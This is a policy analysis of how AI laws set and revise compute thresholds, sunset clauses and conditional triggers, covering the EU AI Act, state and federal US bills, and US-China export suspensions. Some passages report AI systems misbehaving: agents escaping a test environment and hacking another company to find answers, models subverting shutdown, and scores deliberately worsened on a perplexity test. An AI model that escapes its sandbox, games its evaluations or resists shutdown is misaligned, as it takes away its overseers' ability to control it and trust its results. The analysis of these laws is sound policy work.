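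Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, which is close to what Kysar calls dynamic legislation. It would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But once someone trained a model with ten times the compute, the law would stop covering the previous generation, even though those models would be no safer than before. Developers would also find it harder to know in advance whether the law covered them, because that would depend on a competitor's training run.

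### Computation that the thresholds do not count

A model can also become more capable after training if it spends more computation on each task, for example by reasoning at greater length before answering or by making a hundred attempts and keeping the best. This computation does not count towards a threshold based on training compute. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that such thresholds lose much of their value if progress comes increasingly from this source.

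The California and New York laws both count the compute a developer spends on the original training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company cannot stay under 10^26 FLOP by following a modest first run with a huge round of reinforcement learning. The laws still leave out computation by users, which the developer may not control and cannot predict before release.

Heavy use is expensive, which limits how many people can get dangerous results from a small model this way. That limit has weakened as computation has become cheaper, and it never applied to governments or large companies. Still, a threshold for use would be hard to write. The law would have to specify whose computation counts, over what period and for which task, and a developer could not know the answer before training. The EU act is better placed than the state laws because the Commission can designate a model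 based on what it does, regardless of the threshold.

### The Commission's power over the EU threshold

Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and to supplement it with other benchmarks and indicators. Recital 111, part of the act's explanatory preamble, gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust the threshold. The Commission makes these changes through a delegated act, a form of EU regulation that updates details of a law without sending the whole law back to legislators.

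The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the procedure:

1. The Commission consults experts named by the member states and adopts the new figure.
2. It notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments.
3. Either body has three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three.
4. If neither objects, the new figure takes effect.

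A change takes effect unless its opponents gather enough votes to block it. Under the EU treaties, Parliament can object only by a majority of all its members, including those absent, and the Council only by a qualified majority of governments. A change could take effect three to six months after the Commission adopts it. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.7 in that time, which is tolerable.

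The Commission's power also has an end date, though a weak one. It runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews for another five unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end. Under an American sunset clause, by contrast, a power lapses unless the legislature renews it. The Commission must report on how it has used the power nine months before the five years end, and Parliament or the Council can revoke the power at any time.

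However, the Commission has no deadline for amending the threshold, and it mostly decides for itself when a change is necessary. The official text of 27 July 2026, two years after the act entered into force, still had the original threshold of 10^25.

The act's general reviews have firmer dates, though none of them ends any part of the law. Under Article 112, the Commission must consider every year whether to change the list of banned AI practices and the list of high-risk uses. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it must report on several larger matters, including whether the high-risk list needs new categories and whether supervision works. A full evaluation of the act is due by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that.

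Events outside the timetable have already prompted one revision. In July 2026 the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) amended the act and, among other changes, banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Its preamble refers to the yearly review of banned practices, but gives the spread of "nudification" apps as the reason for acting. The ban needed a full legislative vote, whereas a new compute threshold would not.

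### Three state laws with the same number

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish information about each model and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the law's definitions, including the compute figure. It must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and the views of industry, academics and the open-source community.

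The department can only advise, and the threshold will stay at 10^26 until legislators pass a bill. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes the department's role as giving guidance that the legislature may use to redefine who is covered. Legislators may ignore that advice, as Congress did with the RAND report on spaceflight. The National Law Review is therefore too confident when it expects the law's scope to "likely evolve over time" because of the department's review.

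New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she thought the original bill was not specific enough. The amendments, signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act closer to California's, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same 10^26 figure and $500 million revenue test. From 2028, a new office in the Department of Financial Services must report yearly to the governor and legislative leaders and include any updates to the law it recommends.

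*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office can also make rules. It might use this power to settle how developers should count their compute, which could affect whether those near the threshold are covered. But an agency generally cannot change a number set by statute, so a different threshold would probably need a new law.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which also covers models above 10^26 FLOP. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that its most distinctive duty, an independent safety audit, does not begin until 2028.

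The arrangements for revising the Illinois threshold are less clear. A separate bill, described in the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), would have required the state's technology department to review the definitions and recommend updates, but it went back to committee in May. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares the state laws with the draft Great American AI Act, a federal bill that would also use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and yearly recommendations. It notes a duty to update definitions in California and rulemaking power in New York, but mentions neither for Illinois. The comparison is not exhaustive, since it leaves out New York's yearly recommendations.

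| Law | Threshold | Who can change the number | Scheduled review of the number | New vote needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | No fixed date; the Commission must act "when necessary" | No |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Legislature | Yearly advice, due by 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Legislature | Yearly report from 2028 | Probably |
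| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | Legislature | No known duty | Probably |

California and New York let officials adjust one part of their laws. If a federal rule on reporting safety incidents is at least as strict as the state's and is meant to detect or reduce catastrophic risk, the state agency may let developers follow the federal rule instead. If the federal rule stops meeting these conditions, the agency must withdraw that permission. A state can use this conditional trigger without another legislative vote, and its own reporting rules would apply again if federal standards fell below them.

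### Whether to raise the number or lower it

The laws are less clear about what an updated threshold should achieve. California's department must recommend changes so that the definition applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Frontier training runs keep growing, which implies a higher threshold. But if the aim is to catch every model that could help someone build a biological weapon, the threshold would need to fall, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for that ability each year.

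The EU text has the same ambiguity. Under it, the Commission is to reflect "the state of the art", and the text gives algorithmic improvements as an example of what might require a change. The Commission could read this as a reason to lower the threshold below 10^25 if it worried about dangerous abilities, or to raise it well above that if it worried about burdens on ordinary developers.

The choice depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the main danger is new abilities, it makes sense to regulate mainly frontier models, and society will have some time to adapt before cheaper models catch up. If the danger is a specific ability that defences cannot easily counter, the law has to cover smaller models once they have it, and the number of regulated developers will grow. A single compute threshold cannot serve both aims for long. A lower threshold for basic reporting and a higher one for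 audits would help, although none of the four laws sets out to do this for frontier models.

The yearly reviews in California and New York could at least make the disagreement public. They could be more useful if the agencies had to state which abilities they wanted the threshold to cover and how much compute those abilities now require.

### The EU's abandoned standards trigger

The EU also tried to replace a fixed date with a condition. Its AI Act places detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, policing or border control, and those built into regulated products. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. Companies were supposed to have technical standards showing them how to comply by then, but the standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities meant to supervise the system.

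In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* proposed a conditional trigger for the duties. The Commission would first decide whether standards, common specifications or its own guidelines provided enough support. Once it decided that they did, companies would have six months to comply for the listed uses and twelve months for products. Without that decision, the duties would start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

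National governments had doubts. In *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a December presentation to their representatives, European Commission officials argued that the old timetable had failed because it did not match the time needed to prepare. They said the trigger would link the duties to that preparation and the final dates would keep the timing predictable. They added that a decision after 2 June 2027 would serve no purpose for the listed uses, because the duties would begin within six months anyway.

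The trigger could have achieved little. The amending law took force on 27 July 2026. Even if the Commission had made its decision that day, the duties for listed uses would have begun in late January 2027, about ten months before the final date. In return for that possible gain, companies would have had to plan around a date they did not know. They could hardly have predicted the decision from published facts, because the Commission would have been judging whether support it had partly written itself was adequate.

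Legislators dropped the trigger from the final law and kept the two fixed dates that the Commission had proposed as a backstop. The Council settled on fixed dates on 13 March 2026, and two parliamentary committees did the same five days later (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Ireland had argued for fixed dates on grounds of legal certainty, in comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The full Parliament backed them by 569 votes to 45. According to the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*, members wanted "predictability and legal certainty".

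While the delay suspends the rules that define high-risk systems, no system legally counts as high-risk, so related duties elsewhere in the act have no practical effect either. The delay also leaves more systems outside the rules for years, because those already on the market when the duties begin will be mostly exempt until their makers change the design significantly. Public authorities' systems, however, must comply by August 2030.

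It also disrupts the review timetable, which the amending law did not change. The Commission's first four-yearly report is due on 2 August 2028, the day the duties for products begin. The report can draw on only eight months of experience with the listed uses and none with products.

Fixed dates do not solve the original problem, because the standards could be late again. The Commission says that guidelines can fill the gap and that companies can comply without the standards. But the EU postponed the first deadline only six days before it arrived, and companies that are unprepared in late 2027 will remember that. As with the spaceflight learning period, a date that legislators have moved once is easier to move again. Without the backstop, the trigger would have given them less reason to move the dates, since these depended on the support being ready, but the duties might never have started.

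### Rules that wait for cheap compliance

In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) propose a different condition, under which a legislature could pass a rule now but let it take effect only when AI can cheaply do most of the work of complying. They expect AI systems to take over much of this work, such as keeping records, running tests and drafting reports. This approach would reduce the risk of regulating too early and help small companies, which find compliance costs harder to bear.

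Delaying a rule until the cost of compliance falls is attractive for AI in particular, because the progress that makes models more dangerous would also make the rule cheaper to follow. The rule would therefore start sooner if the technology advanced quickly. A legislature might also find it easier to pass costly rules if they took effect only once the cost had fallen.

Deciding when compliance has become cheap would be difficult. Filling in a form may cost almost nothing while a serious test of whether a model can evade its developer's control still takes experts weeks. Regulated companies would know their own costs best and would have reason to overstate them. The legislature would also need to decide whether rules on a dangerous ability should wait until compliance is cheap. A final start date, like the one in the Commission's proposal, would bring the rules into force even if costs never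 fell. A cost-based trigger would work best for routine duties whose costs an outside auditor can check, and worst for emergency restrictions.

### Limiting ability by how well a model predicts text

In November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested measuring ability more directly. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The proposal is for an agreement between companies and has no legal force, but a legislature could borrow the design.

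They suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and a lower score is better. At each point, the model assigns a probability *p* to the word that comes next. Over *N* words, the perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*). If the model gives every correct word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is eight, the same as if it were choosing at random among eight words.

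Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit would not erode as training methods improve. If a new method reached the same perplexity with a third of the compute, the limit would still apply. It would also cover a developer with little money and a very good algorithm. However, a developer can choose its compute before training but can only predict the perplexity.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, a rival company, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that relying on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

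Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or carrying out a long plan without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company whose model has reached the perplexity limit could therefore keep improving the abilities that worry people most. It could also worsen the model's score on purpose, for example by training it to predict the test text badly while leaving its other skills intact. Developers usually try to do well on tests, but a limit would give them a reason to do badly, and a regulator would have to find out whether a poor result was real.

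A regulator could make the threshold harder to game by keeping the test text secret, testing the model at several stages of training and combining perplexity with tests of practical tasks. The EU act already lets the Commission add benchmarks and indicators to its compute threshold. But each addition would also make it harder for a developer to know before training which rules will apply.

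## Expiry dates and conditional pauses in the 2026 US AI bills

Members of Congress wrote expiry dates, conditional triggers and periodic reviews into several AI bills in 2026. The Great American AI Act, a draft that two House members published in June, would have blocked some state AI laws for three years. The bill that replaced it in July would impose a narrower but permanent block. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed two bills that were much stricter. One would stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passes certain laws. The other would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until a new regulator has rules in place. None of these bills had become law by early December.

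### Three years without state rules

The June draft was another attempt to settle a dispute over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Supporters of preemption want one national standard instead of rules that vary by state. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the ban's backers had already tried shortening it to five years.

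Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a narrower ban with a shorter term in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). The bill would have stopped states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could still have regulated how companies deploy and use AI, and applied general laws on matters such as privacy and civil rights. The line between development and use would have been hard to draw, because a state law on chatbots, for example, might require a company to change how it trains the underlying model.

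*Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) says the sunset clause is meant to force Congress "to remain engaged on this issue" and to look again at court rulings and changes in the technology. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) treats the three-year limit as one of the sponsors' concessions to win bipartisan support.

Most of the federal rules would have lapsed on the same day as the preemption. Developers would no longer have had to publish safety plans, report incidents or hire outside auditors. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office in charge of the system, would have closed. Only the whistleblower protection, which covered people who reported breaches of federal AI law, had no end date. It would have stayed in force after most of the duties it was meant to help enforce had ended.

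If Congress had not acted by the deadline, states could generally have enforced their own laws again, including the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Companies would therefore have had the strongest reason to seek renewal. Safety groups would have lost the federal audits but regained the state rules.

The timetable gave the federal rules little time to work. Preemption would have begun at once, but developers would have had up to a year to publish their safety plans and hire auditors. With audits every six months, Congress would have seen about four rounds before the deadline. CAISI's first yearly recommendations were due on 1 January 2028, so if the draft had become law in early 2027, CAISI could have written them before the first audits were due.

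The sunset clauses also lacked a savings clause, so developers' duty to keep their audit records for at least five years would have lapsed after three. Audit reports in CAISI's files would have lost their special exemption from freedom-of-information requests. The general exemption for trade secrets would have remained, but companies might have shared less as the deadline approached.

### Why the time limit won few people over

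More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption clause, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, called preemption a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. He complained that the draft turned state laws from a floor into a ceiling. ARI had already begun advertising against preemption in Trahan's home state. Another safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to loss of control over AI but also opposed preemption.

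House Democrats' commission on AI rejected the draft, saying it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Republicans complained that regulation could undermine innovation, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The White House had also been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

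Industry groups were more supportive. The Information Technology Industry Council welcomed the provisions on research and international standards. NetChoice, another trade association, generally supported the effort but objected to the "aggressive auditing regime". Anthropic's position was closer to the states'. Jung reports that it argued courts should read preemption narrowly and resolve doubtful cases in the states' favour.

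Opponents had reason to doubt that the preemption would end after three years. Congress has repeatedly extended Section 702 and the spaceflight learning period, usually changing little except the date. Even if the preemption had ended on time, states would have been unable to respond during three years in which AI might change a great deal.

### The FRONTIER Act drops the end date

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would block state rules on catastrophic risk only where they cover what developers must disclose, who audits them and which incidents they must report. But *FRONTIER Act* (Obernolte, 2026) sets no end date for this preemption.

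| Provision | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption of state laws | Ends after three years | No end date, but fewer laws affected |
| Safety plans and incident reports | End after three years | No end date |
| Outside audits | End after three years | No end date |
| Body in charge | CAISI, which closes after three years | A new Commerce Department official |
| Whistleblower protection | No end date | None |
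| Emergency orders against a model | None | Lapse after 45 or 90 days |

Some critics of the draft preferred the new bill even though it had no sunset clause. King quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who called the June draft "net-negative as written" and its successor "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". These critics seem to have cared more about the scope of the preemption and the strength of the federal rules than about the expiry date. But Carson objected to the missing date, saying in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill was "permanently tying the hands of states on AI laws".

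It is unclear which state laws the bill would block. The text refers to rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and King takes this to mean new state laws. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists three laws that states have already passed (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315) as examples of the clause's targets.

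Carson also pointed out that preemption would start immediately, while the market for independent assessors would take years to develop. The bill makes this problem worse with a conditional trigger. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed assessor to judge whether their safety measures are adequate, but their one-year deadline would start only when the Commerce Department first licenses an assessor with room for a client. The bill sets no backstop date, so if no organisation qualified, the duty would never begin, and states could not fill the gap. A simpler yearly audit, which checks whether a company follows its own safety plan, would start after a year in any case.

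The bill requires the new Commerce official to review the rules for safety plans every year and the thresholds for coverage at least every two years. The official could raise the thresholds without a new law but could not lower them. King objects that better algorithms could make a lower compute threshold necessary, and the bill itself directs the official to take such advances into account.

The shortest time limits apply to emergency orders, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model:

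1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order. It lapses after 45 days at the latest.
2. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request.
3. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order, which lapses after 90 days.
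4. The Secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point.

Here the executive renews its own power, so a deadlocked Congress cannot end an order by accident. But Congress also loses the bargaining power that a sunset clause normally gives it. The main checks are the duty to publish final orders, the company's right to challenge them in court, and the requirement to lift an order once the danger has passed.

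According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*, the bill was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass by early January 2027.

### A construction ban that only repeal can end

Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop work on new AI data centres, and on upgrades to existing ones, from the day the bill became law. The ban would cover half-finished projects. It would apply to sites that develop or run AI at scale, and to any site above 20 megawatts with densely powered or liquid-cooled servers.

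Construction could resume only after Congress had passed one or more laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews AI products and approves them before release;
- workers share the economic gains, with policies to prevent AI from displacing them;
- new data centres do not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and do create union jobs;
- local communities can reject a data centre.

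One of these laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly, which makes the end condition legally the same as ordinary repeal. If Congress passed every law on the list but left out the sentence ending the moratorium, construction would still be illegal. Congress could also allow construction to resume by passing a one-line law that only ended the moratorium, because the newer law would prevail.

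The list might still matter in bargaining. Companies that wanted to build would need a new law, and members who shared Sanders's aims could demand the listed measures in exchange for their votes. But opponents could offer a plain repeal instead, and the bill assigns nobody to certify that Congress has met the aims. Some would be hard to certify anyway, because it could take years to find out whether a policy had prevented AI from displacing workers.

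The bill also requires the Energy Department to report every quarter on each data centre's water use, emissions, noise, jobs and wages. These reports would help Congress judge the local effects of construction. Congress would learn little from them about whether AI had become safer, although the bill's findings are mostly about the dangers of AI itself.

### An export ban that depends on foreign laws

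The moratorium bill's export section contains a real trigger. The Commerce Department would have to block certain sales to any country without laws "comparable" to those on Sanders's list. The ban would cover chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres or other large-scale AI work. A country could regain access by passing comparable laws. This is a rival-conduct trigger, though it would apply to allies too.

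Under the nuclear test law of 1992, a foreign test freed the United States from its own ban. Sanders's bill works the other way. A foreign country's laws could free that country from an American export ban, but nothing a foreign country did would affect the moratorium at home, so American companies would have to stop building data centres even if China continued.

Any country would find the trigger difficult to satisfy. The United States would not have the listed laws when the export ban began, so it would be asking other governments to adopt them first. Few governments, if any, are likely to have combined prior approval of AI products with union labour standards and a local veto over construction. Even a country that stopped building data centres would not qualify without the other laws.

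The test could also be too easy to pass, because it requires only that a country have comparable laws in effect, and a government might rarely enforce them. The bill does not define "comparable", which leaves the Commerce Department to decide. A president who wanted to sell chips to a particular country could press the department to interpret that country's laws generously.

A law that ended the moratorium and let construction resume would leave the export ban in force unless Congress repealed the ban too.

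Sanders cites several industry leaders in the bill's findings to show that they accept the case for a pause. Two of them had attached a condition that the moratorium does not include. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had also paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

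### The superintelligence ban and its open-ended pause

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. They cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to find answers to their assignment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

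*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers a system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to reach that level. The second covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

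The bill's threshold is lower than its title suggests, because the word "match" would include a system only as capable as people. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities. The ban might therefore cover products already on sale, an objection Reason (November 2026) makes in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*.

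According to Reason, the bill also outlaws systems with listed "precursor" traits. These probably include the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, gives as an example of a banned ability. Testers can look for a specific behaviour like this more easily than they can compare a system with human intelligence in general. But a model may show the behaviour only under rare conditions, so a developer could break the law without knowing it.

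The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, and the sponsors' summary mentions no review of it. The findings of Sanders's data centre bill, however, quote a call by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others for a conditional ban, which could end after "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". The practical difference may be small, because Congress would probably have to decide whether that consensus existed and could repeal a permanent ban on the same grounds.

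The pause on other advanced AI development would last until a new cabinet-level agency was "up and running" and had set rules and a process for reviewing models. Unlike the data centre moratorium, it could end without another vote in Congress.

This trigger gives the executive much control over how long the pause lasts. A president who wanted development to resume could choose an agency head who would issue weak rules quickly, while a president who opposed AI could delay the rules. The summary gives no deadline for the rules or final date for the pause. The FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days for its first rules, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration expected to need about five years for its first rules to protect space passengers. A new department would also need money, staff and a Senate-confirmed leader before it could start.

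### Whether the United States would stop alone

In the summary, neither the ban nor the pause depends on what China or any other country does. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements, work with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The ban would still apply in the United States if those efforts failed.

The obvious objection to a US pause is that China could continue, and the United States would then lose its lead without removing the danger. Hassabis and Amodei's conditions for a pause reflect this concern. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act also present their bill as compatible with competition. Representative Erin Houchin, one of its Republican sponsors, said both innovation and guardrails were needed "to stay ahead of our adversaries".

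Sanders and Casar reply in part with their international programme. Sanders called for a ban on uncontrollable systems "at home and around the world". They also argue that the companies are losing control of what they build. If so, a country that built superintelligence first would gain little, because it could not control the system either.

This reply is persuasive for a system that would escape any owner's control. It is weaker for the other advanced models the pause would cover, because some of them could give a rival a real military or economic advantage. Export controls might slow that rival, but only to the extent that it relied on American hardware.

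Reason reported in November that Casar now wanted the next Congress to prioritize a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Sanders again urged a pause and a ban in a Senate speech in early December, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Newsweek, December 2026). The Democrats' control of both chambers from January may make hearings and votes easier to get, but President Trump could still veto a bill.

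### Three years set against the forecasts

If a law like the June draft took effect at the start of 2027, developers would have until the start of 2028 to publish their safety plans, and the law would expire at the start of 2030.

The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If these forecasts are right, the most important changes could come before the law's main duties begin, and about two years before Congress has to reconsider it.

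Other researchers expect much slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate published by Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion yielding AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. Congress would have to renew a three-year law four times to keep it in force until then, and could deadlock at each deadline.

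Forecasts also change too quickly to be a good basis for an end date. Before the November update, the AI Futures Project author with the earliest forecast gave a 50% chance that automated researchers would arrive before 2029. A law that expired in early 2030 would have fitted that forecast fairly well, but under the group's new estimates it would come up for renewal much too late.

If a decisive change in AI is equally likely to come at any point in a three-year term, the deadline will arrive an average of 18 months after the change. The average wait would be six months with a one-year term and about six weeks with a 90-day emergency order. Congress could act earlier in each case, but it often does not act without a deadline.

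Three years is a long time in AI development, but a shorter term would make it harder to build the institutions that the law depends on. An audit firm would have to hire scarce specialists, obtain a licence and find clients. Under the June draft, it could have counted on only about two years of work after the audits began. With a one-year term, few firms would have made that effort.

The FRONTIER Act handles this better in one respect, because it sets different timetables for different parts of the law. The duties and the audit system would be permanent, the rules for safety plans would be reviewed yearly, and an emergency order would need a new finding every 90 days. Preemption is the exception, because states could not act on the same subjects however much AI changed, even if the federal assessments never started.

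Congress could tie preemption to the federal system's performance instead of to a date or a forecast. State rules on audits could stay in force until licensed assessors were working, and could return if the federal rules became weaker than the state ones. California and New York already attach a similar condition to their rules on incident reports. Someone outside the Commerce Department would have to decide whether the condition still held, because the department would otherwise be judging its own work.

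## The US-China export truce and proposed freezes on chip sales

In November 2025 the United States and China each suspended a set of export restrictions against the other for one year. When the year ran out in November 2026, both extended the suspensions by two months, to 10 January 2027, rather than restoring the restrictions or ending them permanently. They had agreed to the extension in September but issued the legal orders only in the last few days.

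These end dates come from executive acts, which either government can change without a vote. Two bills in Congress would instead set by law how long China must wait for advanced AI chips. The SAFE CHIPS Act would stop licences for 30 months, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would set performance limits that officials could not revise for at least two years. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, but party leaders had agreed to put a version of the AI OVERWATCH Act into the annual defence bill.

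### What each side suspended

The US Commerce Department keeps lists of foreign companies that need a licence to receive certain American goods. Listed companies could often avoid this requirement by buying through a subsidiary. In September 2025 the department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the limits to any company at least half-owned by listed ones.

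On 9 October China announced its own controls on additional rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and electronics, and on the technology for processing them. According to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026), the controls also covered industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. The most ambitious rule would have required manufacturers outside China to get a Chinese licence to export any product in which controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the value.

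Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea three weeks later and agreed to a pause. The table shows the main export measures and the Chinese tariff that the truce suspended.

| Suspended measure | First end date | New end date | What returns if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 | Licence requirements for companies at least half-owned by listed ones |
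| China's October 2025 controls | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 | Controls on more rare earths, related technology and foreign products containing them |
| China's export ban on 16 US entities | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 | A ban on selling them goods with military uses |
| China's extra tariff on US goods | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 | 24 percentage points on top of the 10 percent still in force |
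| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 | Refusal of most exports to the US, and stricter checks on graphite |

Every measure in the table still exists. The Affiliates Rule, for example, remains in the federal regulations under a stay, an order that delays its effect. When the stay ends, the rule applies again without a new decision. A sunset clause usually ends a restriction, but here the relief expires and the restriction returns.

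The two governments gave different accounts of what China had promised. The White House said in a November 2025 fact sheet that China would also issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. It said this would in effect remove controls that China had imposed since 2023. In its statement after the summit, the Chinese commerce ministry promised only to suspend the October measures for a year and study the details.

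Beijing did later suspend the gallium ban and grant some general licences, but its narrower version has proved more accurate. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) distinguishes the October expansion of rare earth controls from an earlier set from April 2025. China kept the earlier set, so it could still slow or refuse many shipments during the truce. Although China suspended the ban on the 16 American entities, exporters selling to them still have to apply to the ministry, which grants licences to those that meet its requirements, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

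### Two more months

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September, about six weeks before the deadline. CNA's *Five takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi in Washington* (2026) noted that the United States had secured an extension at the summit, "but only a short one". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two-month extension would give both sides more time to see what they could do on the economy.

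Companies had known since September what the leaders intended, but they had no legal text to rely on until the last week before each suspension was due to end. The American order, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), was filed on the afternoon of 5 November and published on 9 November, the day the suspension was due to end. China announced most of its extensions on 9 November too, one day before its own deadline. People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported that China extended the gallium suspension on 24 November, three days before it was due to end.

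The terms hardly changed. gCaptain's *China Extends US Trade Truce by Two Months* (2026) also lists special port fees for American-linked ships and restrictions on 11 American companies among the Chinese measures. The United States extended the suspension of its own measures against Chinese shipping. The two sides had also proposed $60 billion of reciprocal tariff cuts after the September summit, but they had not finalised the plan by the end of the year.

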